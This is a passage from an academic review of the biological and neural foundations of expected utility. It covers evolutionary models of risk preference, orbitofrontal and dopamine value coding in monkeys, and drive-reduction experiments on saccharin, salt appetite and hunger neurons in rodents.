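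In Price and Jones's model, an animal can't observe its long-run fitness within its lifetime, so it relies on shorter-term measures such as expected fertility and survival. If conditions vary from year to year, these averages overstate how fast its type will grow. Price and Jones propose that the animal corrects for this by giving the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its actual probability. The formula has the same form as Buchak's. For the shared gamble of 4 or 1, the right weight on the even chance of 4 is 1/3, because 1 + 1/3 × (4 − 1) = 2, the type's true growth factor. With this weight, the animal correctly chooses the safe 2.2 over the gamble.

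However, a shared gamble with even chances of 9 and 1 has a geometric mean of 3, so the right weight on the 9 is 1/4. No single weighting function is exactly right for both gambles. Price and Jones accept that the best weights depend on the gambles an organism faces, and claim only that the weights should be pessimistic. The result also depends on their assumption that utility can measure fertility or survival but cannot adjust for fluctuations over time. Without this restriction, logarithmic utility would handle purely shared risks with no probability weighting.

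Observed probability weights only partly fit the model. People are pessimistic about large chances of a gain but optimistic about small ones, and two of the three monkeys in Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues' 2022 experiment were optimistic about even chances. Price and Jones reply that the usual estimates for people do not separate probability weights from the shape of the utility function.

### How much does shared luck matter?

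In 2013 Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes challenged the model's assumption that generations come in discrete steps. In their version, births and deaths happen continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. If a population grows at 3% a year in good conditions and 1% in bad ones, and conditions are good half the time, its long-run growth rate is the same as if it grew at a steady 2%. Selection therefore neither favours nor penalises this variation shared across the population. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* extends this approach and separates changes in birth and death rates, for which expected utility holds, from disasters that suddenly shrink the population.

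Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, answer that real animals don't reproduce at the same rate at every age. When the rate varies with age, shared risk usually, but not always, becomes worse than separate risk again. If all individuals reproduce at a single age, the continuous model gives essentially the same results as the original.

In a third kind of risk, a child's fortunes tend to resemble its parent's. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) finds that such risks produce faster growth than either separate or shared risks. In the example of 4 or 1 offspring, suppose three children in four have the same luck as their parent. The type then multiplies by about 3.1 per generation instead of 2.5, because lucky parents have more children and most of those children are lucky too. Again, an individual's own odds are not enough to tell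 which gamble selection favours.

Shared disasters may also affect the discount factor. In Robson and Robalino's model, the discount rate equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died, which they put at about 5.5% a year for hunter-gatherers. Actual growth was close to zero over most of human history, so deaths must have offset nearly all of this. Ordinary mortality of about 2% a year is too low to do so, but a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe that only 3% survive would lower long-run growth by another 3.5 points, while adding only about one point to an individual's yearly risk of death. This would account for a discount factor of about 0.95 a year.

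Robson and Robalino also describe an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino on whether people dislike shared risk. Participants stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. When playing alone, participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average. They took less risk when 30 other people faced the same laser, whether they chose for the whole group or only for themselves. This extra caution disappeared when the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so that a shot that hit it tended to miss the others.

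A person's own odds for each stack were the same throughout, so the results conflict with expected utility over one's own earnings. They are compatible with expected utility over pairs of outcomes, one's own and other people's. The effect is in the direction Robson predicted, but the theory concerns risks shared by very large populations. Robson and Robalino suggest that people apply a rule of thumb from such risks to groups of 31. The experiment can't show where this caution came from.

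### Fitness-maximising animals with intransitive choices

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that an animal can break transitivity while maximising its fitness. One reason, according to a 2014 paper by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston, is that the food an animal can see now may indicate what it will find later.

Suppose food A contains 5 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, B contains 8 and takes 2 minutes, and C contains 10 and takes 3. An animal cannot look for other food while it eats. Different pairs of these foods occur in places with different amounts of other food, and the animal has learned this.

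| Foods on offer | Energy available elsewhere, per minute | Net gain from each food | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | A: 5 − 4 = 1; B: 8 − 8 = 0 | A |
| B and C | 3 | B: 8 − 6 = 2; C: 10 − 9 = 1 | B |
| A and C | 1 | A: 5 − 1 = 4; C: 10 − 3 = 7 | C |

An observer who recorded only the foods would report a cycle in the animal's preferences. The animal maximises its energy gain every time, and its ranking would be transitive if it expected the same surroundings in all three cases. Differences in hunger similarly explained apparent inconsistencies in starlings' choices, but expectations are harder to equalise than hunger. An animal might even carry its expectations into a laboratory, where the pair on offer predicts nothing about its surroundings.

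### A utility function or a set of special tools?

The models so far determine which choices would spread, but not how an animal makes them. Robson argues that evolution would supply a utility function, and borrows an analogy from the economist Kenneth Binmore. An owner who can't supervise a firm's daily work gives the manager an incentive and lets them work out the details. Similarly, evolution can build in a liking for certain foods, while the individual works out where to find them today.

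The number of offspring would be a poor guide for the individual because each animal has so few. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once and sticks with the more successful, tossing a coin if they tie, settles on B a third of the time, a mistake that an individual born with a preference for A avoids.

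A utility function may also be a more compact way to encode preferences. Specifying the better option in every pair of 100 foods takes 4,950 instructions, whereas specifying a utility for each food takes 100, plus the machinery for comparing utilities. And an animal with a utility function can respond sensibly to a situation its ancestors never met.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, use the analogy to explain why people care about things other than offspring. They suggest that mates with compatible immune systems smell pleasant, so that people can choose well without knowing about immunity. In their model, an individual whose utility is its number of offspring plus a suitable term for its actions makes the best choice, given both what evolution has built in and what the individual can observe.

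In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson compares utility maximisers with only one alternative, an automaton whose genes dictate each choice. Evolution could instead have produced many specialised mechanisms, each for a recurring problem such as finding food, choosing a mate or detecting cheats. Different problems have different solutions, so a specialised mechanism may be quicker and more reliable than a general one. A collection of specialised mechanisms can also be flexible, because different circumstances activate different ones.

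Vromen also disputes the argument from economy. An automaton need not store a separate instruction for each pair of foods, and a utility maximiser must spend effort comparing options every time it chooses. Moreover, Robson's account of how an animal learns about new gambles assumes that it can already feel utility and keep a running total of its results, so the account presupposes some of what it is meant to explain.

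Vromen is right that Robson has not shown that a utility function would beat a well-designed set of rules. Which does better depends partly on how often our ancestors faced new problems, for which Robson's mechanism is better suited, rather than familiar ones. Behaviour alone may not show which mechanism an animal uses. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding places with unknown chances of success and came within 5% of the best possible result. But biologists have found simple rules of thumb that do nearly as well as full calculation in such tasks. Animals that followed such rules could obey the vNM axioms in familiar conditions and break them elsewhere.

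Robson's recent work also suggests that the utility function is less stable. Robson and Robalino assume that an animal perceives amounts imprecisely, sorting them into a few levels, and guesses which of two amounts is larger when both fall in the same level. With a single dividing line, it makes the fewest mistakes if the line is at the median of the amounts it usually meets, and it then chooses the smaller amount 25% of the time. With nine lines, the best positions are the deciles, and the error rate falls to 5%. If food becomes more plentiful, the lines should move up, so a meal that once ranked high now ranks low. An animal that valued gambles on such a scale would change its attitude to risk as its surroundings changed, and its choices in different seasons might fit no single utility function.

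## Whether the brain compares options on a single scale of value

Many neuroscientists believe that the brain rates all options on one scale, called a common currency, and selects the option with the highest rating. The definition in Sripada (2026), *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires such a scale to represent how much better one option is than another, not just which is better.

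### Neurons that follow value

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues recorded single neurons there while rhesus monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple. The researchers can then value every offer in the same units and compare these values with the neurons' firing rates.

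*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes the three groups of neurons that these experiments identified. The firing of "offer value" cells varies with the value of one particular juice. "Chosen value" cells follow the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and "chosen juice" cells indicate which juice that is. According to Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, the coding stays the same whatever the alternative, which would help keep choices transitive.

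The cells adapt to the range of offers, however. If the best offer of a juice doubles in value, each unit of value adds half as many spikes. Suppose one juice usually ranges in value from 0 to 2 and another from 0 to 4. An offer of the first juice worth 1.5 would produce 75% of the maximum response, while an offer of the second worth 2 would produce only 50%, so a brain that compared raw firing rates would choose the worse offer. But changing the ranges did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the circuit must correct for the adaptation.

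A single scale of value matters most when the options differ more than two juices do. The evidence on such choices comes mainly from brain scans of people. Sripada cites studies in which activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of food, money, attractive faces and social gains, and predicted how people traded one of these goods for another.

### Dopamine and the shape of utility

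Neurons that release dopamine respond less directly to reward. In an experiment from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, a thirsty monkey heard a tone shortly before it got juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned that the tone predicted juice, they fired at the tone instead of the juice, and if no juice came, their firing dropped at the time it was due. Most researchers interpret this as a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many reinforcement-learning programs use the same quantity to update their estimates.

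The reward in this calculation could be an amount of juice or its utility. To find out which, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured two monkeys' utility functions from their choices under risk. Both monkeys sought risk when the rewards were small and avoided it when they were larger, so their utility curves rose more and more steeply at first and then flattened. The curves also predicted which guaranteed amounts the monkeys would consider as good as gambles they had not yet faced.

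The dopamine responses followed these curves rather than the physical amounts, so an unexpected extra drop should produce a larger response where the curve is steep than where it is flat. Because the researchers derived the curves from choices between gambles, the responses closely match utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. But a curve that relates utility to the amount of one reward doesn't show that different kinds of reward share a scale.

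### Axioms for a prediction error

Nobody can observe a monkey's reward or expectations directly, so most tests of the prediction-error theory assume that reward is proportional to juice or money and that expectations follow a particular learning rule. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, object that such a test can fail because these assumptions are wrong, even if the theory is right. A test can also succeed without distinguishing prediction error from reward. When they simulated one published experiment, the two followed almost the same path, so a brain area that simply tracked reward would have appeared to code the error.

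They asked instead what pattern the signal must show to be a prediction error under at least one definition of reward and expectation. They state three axioms for their data, which are the amounts of dopamine released when a lottery yields a prize.

- Coherent prize dominance: if one prize releases more dopamine than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can yield both.
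- Coherent lottery dominance: if a prize releases more dopamine when it comes from lottery p than from lottery q, so does any other prize that both can yield.
- No surprise equivalence: all prizes that were certain in advance release the same amount.

With only two possible prizes, a signal meets these conditions if and only if it can be a prediction error. More prizes require further axioms. To see how the test separates rival theories, suppose the prizes are $10 and nothing, reward equals dollars, and surprise is 1 minus the probability of what happened.

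| Event | Prediction error | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 from a 10% chance of $10 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Nothing from a 10% chance of $10 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $10 from a 90% chance of $10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nothing from a 90% chance of $10 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $10 for certain | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nothing for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A signal that measures only reward violates the "no surprise equivalence" axiom, because it is 10 for a certain $10 and 0 for a certain $0, though neither is a surprise. A signal that measures only surprise violates both dominance axioms. For example, it is higher for winning than for losing when the chance of $10 is 10%, but lower when the chance is 90%.

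*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* found that activity in the human striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so a brain area can fail the test. *Measuring beliefs and rewards* reports that the nucleus accumbens, which is rich in dopamine receptors, also passed, with separate signals for positive and negative errors. Brain scans measure changes in blood flow, not dopamine, but according to *Neuroeconomics* (2014), a later study found that dopamine itself satisfies the axioms.

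Passing the test implies that some reward function orders the tested prizes and lotteries, but not that the reward the brain predicts from a lottery is the average of the rewards of its prizes. Caplin and Dean treat the averaging claim as a more specific version of the theory, which needs its own test. An animal that violates the independence axiom could therefore have dopamine signals that satisfy all three of Caplin and Dean's axioms.

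### The amygdala and the continuity axiom

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) directly tested whether neurons comply with one of the vNM axioms. In two rhesus monkeys, the researchers recorded from the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps attach value to what an animal sees.

In one task, the monkeys made no choices but saw a symbol showing the probability of a reward, then a bar showing its size. Of 156 neurons, 27 responded to probability, 39 to size and 10 to both. The researchers then picked three gambles for each monkey to compare with a guaranteed reward. In separate choice tests, the monkey had liked the first gamble less than the guaranteed reward, the second equally and the third more. On average, neurons responded less to the first gamble than to the guaranteed reward,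 about the same to the second and more to the third. However, the responses to the gambles came from probability neurons and those to the guaranteed reward from size neurons, and the researchers had rescaled each neuron's activity before comparing them. The match between responses and preferences therefore doesn't establish that any one neuron represented both options on the same scale.

The other task provides better evidence. The monkey saw two pictures, one after the other, and then chose between them. A bar with each picture showed the size of its reward, but the monkey had to learn from experience how often each picture led to a reward. Of 233 neurons, 28 responded to both the probability and the size of the reward when the first picture appeared.

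For each of these neurons, the researchers calculated a neuronal indifference point. Suppose a neuron fires 12 times a second for a fixed option, and its response to a gamble rises steadily from 8 at a probability of 0.3 to 16 at 0.7. The two responses are equal at 0.5, which is the neuron's indifference point. If the neuron represents the monkey's own values, the monkey should choose the gamble half the time at that probability. Across different sets of options, the neuronal and behavioural indifference points were significantly correlated in 16 of the 28 neurons.

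On average the two points differed by only 0.008, but the standard deviation was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many individual estimates must have been far off, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Grabenhorst and colleagues also accept that any neuron that fires more for larger and likelier rewards would show some trade-off between the two. It is the agreement between this trade-off and each monkey's choices that suggests the neurons reflect subjective value.

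None of this tests independence, the axiom that monkeys' choices violate more often. Continuity requires only that an indifference point exist, and one will exist for almost any smooth way of combining probability with size. A neuron could satisfy continuity and still violate independence. For example, it might weight probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's median participant did and fire in proportion to the weighted amount of juice. It would then respond less to an 80% chance of 0.4 ml (0.607 × 0.4 = 0.24) than to a certain 0.3 ml, and the two responses would become equal at some higher probability, as continuity requires. But with both probabilities divided by four, it would respond more to a 20% chance of 0.4 ml (0.104) than to a 25% chance of 0.3 ml (0.087), which violates independence.

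To detect this, an experimenter would have to record responses to both pairs over a wide range of probabilities. Grabenhorst and colleagues say their design was not suited to measuring probability weighting in neurons. They cite earlier work that found such weighting in the orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum and dopamine neurons. Those findings suggest that some neural value signals do not follow expected-utility theory.

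### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. They point out that a person can choose between an orange and a car without assigning a value to either. A very thirsty person takes the orange, and one who has to travel takes the car.

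People can often choose using a heuristic rather than a single scale of value. With the "priority heuristic", for example, a person compares options on the most important attribute and takes the better one if the difference is large enough. Otherwise, the person moves on to the next attribute. Hayden and Niv note that this procedure can produce the Allais pattern and several kinds of intransitive choice without giving any option a total value.

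An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an actor-critic program, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. When the result is better than expected, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets as much juice as possible, but nobody could tell from its weights that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

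Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues that is consistent with this view. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They were then asked to choose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair. They tended to choose the punishing option, perhaps because they had got used to choosing it. A learner that rated each option only relative to its partner would make the same mistake. The result is therefore evidence against the brain using values that hold across contexts, but not against every kind of valuation.

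The recordings are open to similar doubts. In an early study by Léon Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa's group attributes such changes to adaptation, but Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the neurons signal a preference between the available options. Because experimenters infer value from choice, anything that influences choice will correlate with value, including attention, the vigour of a movement and the identity of the reward.

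They propose a stricter test. Two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. There would be no reason to expect this if the response encoded the identity of each picture. The test would work whatever the shape of the monkey's utility function, because both displays signal the same amount of juice.

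### One attribute at a time

If the brain combines an option's attributes into a single value before comparing options, some neurons should reflect that value. *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) tested this in 322 orbitofrontal neurons from two rhesus monkeys. Each option consisted of two bars, one for the sweetness of a drink and one for the probability of getting it. The colour of a bar showed whether taller meant better or worse. Because the bars were separate, an eye tracker could show which attribute a monkey was looking at.

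The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed opposite rules, but not when the two bars within an option did. Their eyes also moved more often between bars for the same attribute than between the two bars of one option. Both findings suggest that the monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability.

The neural results were similar. At any moment, only about 10% of neurons tracked both attributes of the option the monkey went on to choose, and almost none tracked both attributes of the rejected option. Between 20% and 30% tracked a single attribute. Perkins and Rich also found that neurons tended to fire more when the bar the monkey was looking at had a high value, and less when the matching bar of the other option did. This pattern reversed within about 200 milliseconds of the monkey shifting its gaze to the matching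 bar, and there was no sign of a comparison between the options' total values.

Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, argues that these results upset the standard order of events. But comparing attributes first doesn't remove the need for an exchange rate. Let s and p be the sweetness and probability levels of options A and B, and a and b the weights a monkey gives them. Then

(a·s_A + b·p_A) − (a·s_B + b·p_B) = a(s_A − s_B) + b(p_A − p_B).

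The left side computes totals and then compares them, while the right side compares attributes and then adds up the differences. Both lead to the same choice. When one option is sweeter and the other more likely, the brain must still weigh the two differences against each other, and Hayden notes that no one has yet identified this step.

The formula also conflicts with expected-utility theory, which multiplies the utility of a drink by its probability. Perkins and Rich found that the additive rule described the monkeys' choices better than a multiplicative one. Taken literally, this rule would violate the independence axiom, because halving both probabilities would halve the difference between them but leave the difference in sweetness unchanged. That could switch the choice from the likelier drink to the sweeter one. The probabilities in the experiment ranged only from 30% to 70%, so the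 rule may not hold outside that range.

Other studies have found orbitofrontal neurons that do combine attributes. In *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices*, the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of a juice after accounting for the effort needed to get it. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys one option after another, and many neurons coded the difference in value once the second appeared. Perkins and Rich suggest that showing options in sequence may encourage integration, because the animal at first has nothing to compare an option with. They also acknowledge stronger evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex compares total values. The two options in their own study always had the same kinds of attributes, so it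 doesn't show how someone chooses between, say, food and safety.

### Changing the signal

Neurons whose activity varies with value could reflect a choice without contributing to it. Similarly, a car's speedometer correlates almost perfectly with its speed, but moving the needle by hand won't make the car go faster. To test whether the neurons contribute, researchers have to change their activity and see whether the choice changes.

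*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) describes two experiments of this kind on rhesus monkeys. A weak electric current raised the value of individual offers and biased the monkeys' choices as predicted. A strong current disrupted both valuation and comparison and made the choices more variable. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the offer values.

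These studies show that the activity influences choice, which recordings alone could not show. They are less informative about what the neurons represent. A current affects many neighbouring neurons, including any that code attention or the identity of a juice. Stimulation that made one juice more attractive would also bias choice if the cells signalled only a preference between the options at hand, rather than value on a single scale.

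WashU Medicine, where the researchers worked, announced that the 2020 result showed orbitofrontal values to be "a necessary part of making a choice". Establishing that would require silencing the area, and experiments that do so have produced conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial part in rats and found no effect on choices between goods, as they had previously found for the lateral part. The silencing did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in another task, so the method worked. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, silenced the lateral orbital area in mice, the relative values of juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum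 leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum for their economic choices.

The results may conflict because the experiments differed in species, task and exact location, or because neurons in many brain regions track value, so other regions might compensate when one is silent. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) includes in the evidence against the value theory the finding that monkeys could still learn which objects brought rewards after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Padoa-Schioppa replies that the values used in learning and those used in choice need not be the same. A rival theory holds that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of the animal's task, with value as only one part of it.

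### Sripada's defence

Sripada concedes that the brain does not always calculate the value of every option before choosing, but argues that value may play a role elsewhere, such as during learning. Programs that adjust a policy directly try actions, add up the reward that follows, and make those actions more likely if the total is high. That total may combine food with safety, so it acts as a common currency even if the finished policy contains only tendencies to act. Hayden and Niv largely agree, since they accept that reinforcement learning presupposes rewards that can be added together. But they deny that the learner must have a value for each option when it chooses.

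Sripada also argues, less convincingly, that an optimal policy conveys information about value because it indicates which actions maximise value. A list of the best move in every chess position would let someone play perfectly without showing how much better each move was than the alternatives, and Sripada's own definition requires a currency to represent such differences.

A learning method that directly adjusts a policy can still produce option values inside the learner. Battista and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train 20 artificial neural networks to choose between goods, and all 20 developed units that tracked offer value, chosen value and choice, much like the cells in monkeys. But these networks also had to predict future reward, and their training rewarded them for choosing the most valuable offer, so the result doesn't show that every such learner will develop values.

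Sripada next suggests that the brain may use value to choose among its systems instead of among options. Suppose a planning system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a habit system simply favours B without assigning values. These outputs are not comparable, but the brain could still estimate how worthwhile it is to follow each system, given its past accuracy, speed and effort. Wouter Kool and colleagues found that people planned more when the stakes were higher, but not in a task where planning failed to improve accuracy. If people simply planned whenever stakes were high, they would have planned more in that task too.

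The same idea could explain how people choose heuristics. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that people learn how well each strategy works for each type of problem, after allowing for the time it takes. Their model did better than three simpler ones in four learning experiments. If they are right, the learned value of the priority heuristic explains why someone uses it to choose a flat. The person need not give each flat a value, and their choices between flats need not fit a utility function.

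Sripada also argues that a mechanism can use value without satisfying the axioms. Suppose an employer likes two candidates equally, A for personality and B for work ethic. A third candidate, S, closely resembles A. In experiments of this kind, adding S takes choices mainly from A and leaves B's share almost unchanged, so the preference between A and B seems to depend on S.

In the multi-attribute decision field theory model, the employer's attention moves at random between the two qualities. Each comparison adds to a running total for each candidate until one total reaches a threshold. If attention favours work ethic half the time, the employer chooses B about half the time. When attention favours personality, A and S both gain and random noise determines which one wins, so the employer chooses each about a quarter of the time. The model's choices depend on which candidates are on offer,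 even though it always compares them on a single scale.

The reply has a cost, because finding a common currency in the brain would then not show that the animal obeys the vNM axioms.

If value can act during learning, at the moment of choice or in the selection of a strategy, it is harder to say what evidence would count against the theory. Sripada answers that each proposed mechanism can be disproved separately, and that the theory is false wherever simple rules or rankings alone explain choice better. The evidence for several of these mechanisms is still contested. Even Sripada does not claim that the brain gives each option an overall value when people choose by heuristic.

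## Whether meeting a bodily need is what makes an outcome rewarding

The idea that outcomes are rewarding because they meet bodily needs has three versions. In simple drive reduction, Clark Hull's theory, the reward is the actual reduction in a deficit. In the learned version, which homeostatic reinforcement learning adopts, the reward is the reduction the animal expects. In the anticipatory version, the animal also acts to prevent future deficits.

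### Sweetness without calories

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Simple drive reduction can't explain this. The rats also went on responding as the sweetness kept arriving without calories. This counts against the reply a follower of Hull could make, that sweetness had become rewarding through its past association with food, because a reward acquired that way should fade.

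Keramati and Gutkin's explanation is that animals overestimate saccharin's food value. This has the same difficulty, because an animal that learns from experience should eventually correct the mistake. The explanation works better if, as they allow, the estimate is partly set by evolution, which would limit how much experience can change it.

However, calories also affect how rewarding a food is. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it. But taste without nutritional value was a much weaker reinforcer and, unlike sucrose, did not lead animals to work harder over time. Sweetness therefore seems to be somewhat rewarding in itself, and more so when calories follow.

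### Food that bypasses the mouth

In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen gave hungry rats milk in one arm of a maze. Some rats drank it, while others received it through a tube into the stomach. Both groups learned to choose that arm, but the rats that drank the milk learned faster. The tube-fed rats learned without tasting the milk, which supports Hull's theory. The difference in speed is also consistent with the theory, because Miller's colleagues found that milk reduced hunger more quickly when rats drank it than when it went straight into the stomach.

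Later experiments gave less support to simple drive reduction. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, describes how Holman re-examined a claim that rats would press a bar for food delivered directly to the stomach. In the original experiments, the food was cold and passed through a tube in the nose, so the rats could feel it in their throats. When Holman warmed the food or used a tube that bypassed the throat, few rats learned to press. Those that did licked and gnawed the bar as though they were eating it. When the bar retracted, leaving little chance to lick it, the rats stopped working for food. They worked if each delivery came with a weak saccharin solution, but would not press for the solution alone.

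Keramati and Gutkin discuss a similar experiment with water. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. In a related test, animals that received different proportions of their water by each route all stopped after about the same total. Relieving thirst was therefore enough to stop the animals drinking, but did not by itself reinforce the action that relieved it. This fits the learned version, in which an animal estimates the benefit of water from its taste and feel.

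Food delivered straight to the stomach can teach an animal which flavours to prefer. In an experiment presented as a test of Hull's theory, Holman gave hungry rats one flavour of saccharin followed by eggnog through a stomach tube, and another flavour followed by water. The rats later chose the flavour paired with eggnog about 65% of the time in the first 20 minutes of a test. In 1988 Sclafani and a colleague found an even stronger preference, 96%, in rats that had unlimited food and so had little hunger to relieve, although relief from hunger had seemed a natural explanation for Holman's result.

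Sugars provide a more direct test. Sclafani reports that hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a glucose-like substance that supplies no energy, but did not learn to prefer one paired with fructose, which does supply energy. A sensor in the intestine detects glucose and similar molecules but does not respond to fructose. Energy was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of learning. The learned version can explain the results if the gut, like the tongue, provides only an estimate of how the food will affect the body.

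### Salt that suddenly becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever disliked. A metal lever slid into the rat's cage as a sound played, and a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting. A second lever preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever.

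The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that create a craving for salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change. Once the rats had recovered from the shortage, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

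Robinson and Berridge attribute the result to incentive salience, the property that makes a cue attractive and its reward "wanted". According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the idea builds on work by Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts. Toates added that this power depends on the animal's state when it meets the cue, so the smell of food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

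Robinson and Berridge combine what the animal has learned with its present state. If we ignore events after the cue, its incentive salience is

r + log κ,

where r is the value the animal has learned for the cue and κ represents its current state. In the state in which it learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If a salt shortage raises log κ to 5, the lever's value becomes 3, and the rat approaches it without any new learning.

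However, κ can't be the same for every cue. If it were, the shortage would also have made the sugar lever and the control lever more attractive. The rat must remember which lever predicts saltiness, and some mechanism must make saltiness attractive when the body lacks sodium. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rat needs this sensory memory, but the formula doesn't explain how the brain matches the taste to the need.

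The experiment rules out a learner that stores a single value for each cue and changes it only after a new outcome, because such a learner would keep avoiding the salt lever until it had tasted salt in its new state. Simple drive reduction does not explain the result either, because the rats had never relieved a salt shortage by approaching the lever. The result fits a version of drive reduction in which the animal learns to predict the taste and then works out how far it would reduce the present deficit. Keramati and Gutkin describe a learner of this kind, but it must know without experience that salty things relieve a sodium shortage.

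Stored values may still govern deliberate actions. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not start performing an action that had produced salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. In other experiments, rats pressed a lever distinctively linked to salt without first tasting it again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results differ because a distinctive cue itself becomes attractive. These experiments do not settle whether the brain uses a common currency, since it could calculate a value afresh and still place it on a single scale.

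In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), tasting salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal, but after sodium depletion the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) reproduces this kind of change with a homeostatic reinforcement learner.

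Incentive salience can also change without a bodily deficit. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) applies the theory to experiments where amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine, changed how attractive a cue for sugar was. No version of drive reduction predicts this unless the drug imitates a need. Robinson and Berridge suggest that similar changes in the brain could make addicts crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy.

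But incentive salience has trouble explaining anticipatory responses. In the ethanol experiment described earlier, rats learned to raise their temperature when a cue warned of an injection that would lower it. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the rats' temperature was still normal when the cue appeared, so their current state gave them no reason to respond. The anticipatory version doesn't have this problem.

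### Hunger neurons

Hunger depends partly on AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become more active when an animal goes without food. J. Nicholas Betley and colleagues proposed in 2015 that this activity is unpleasant and that animals learn to seek whatever reduces it. This is a form of drive reduction in which the animal learns to reduce a signal in the brain rather than a deficit in the body. In their experiments, mice avoided flavours and places paired with artificial activation of these neurons, and hungry mice preferred those paired with silencing them.

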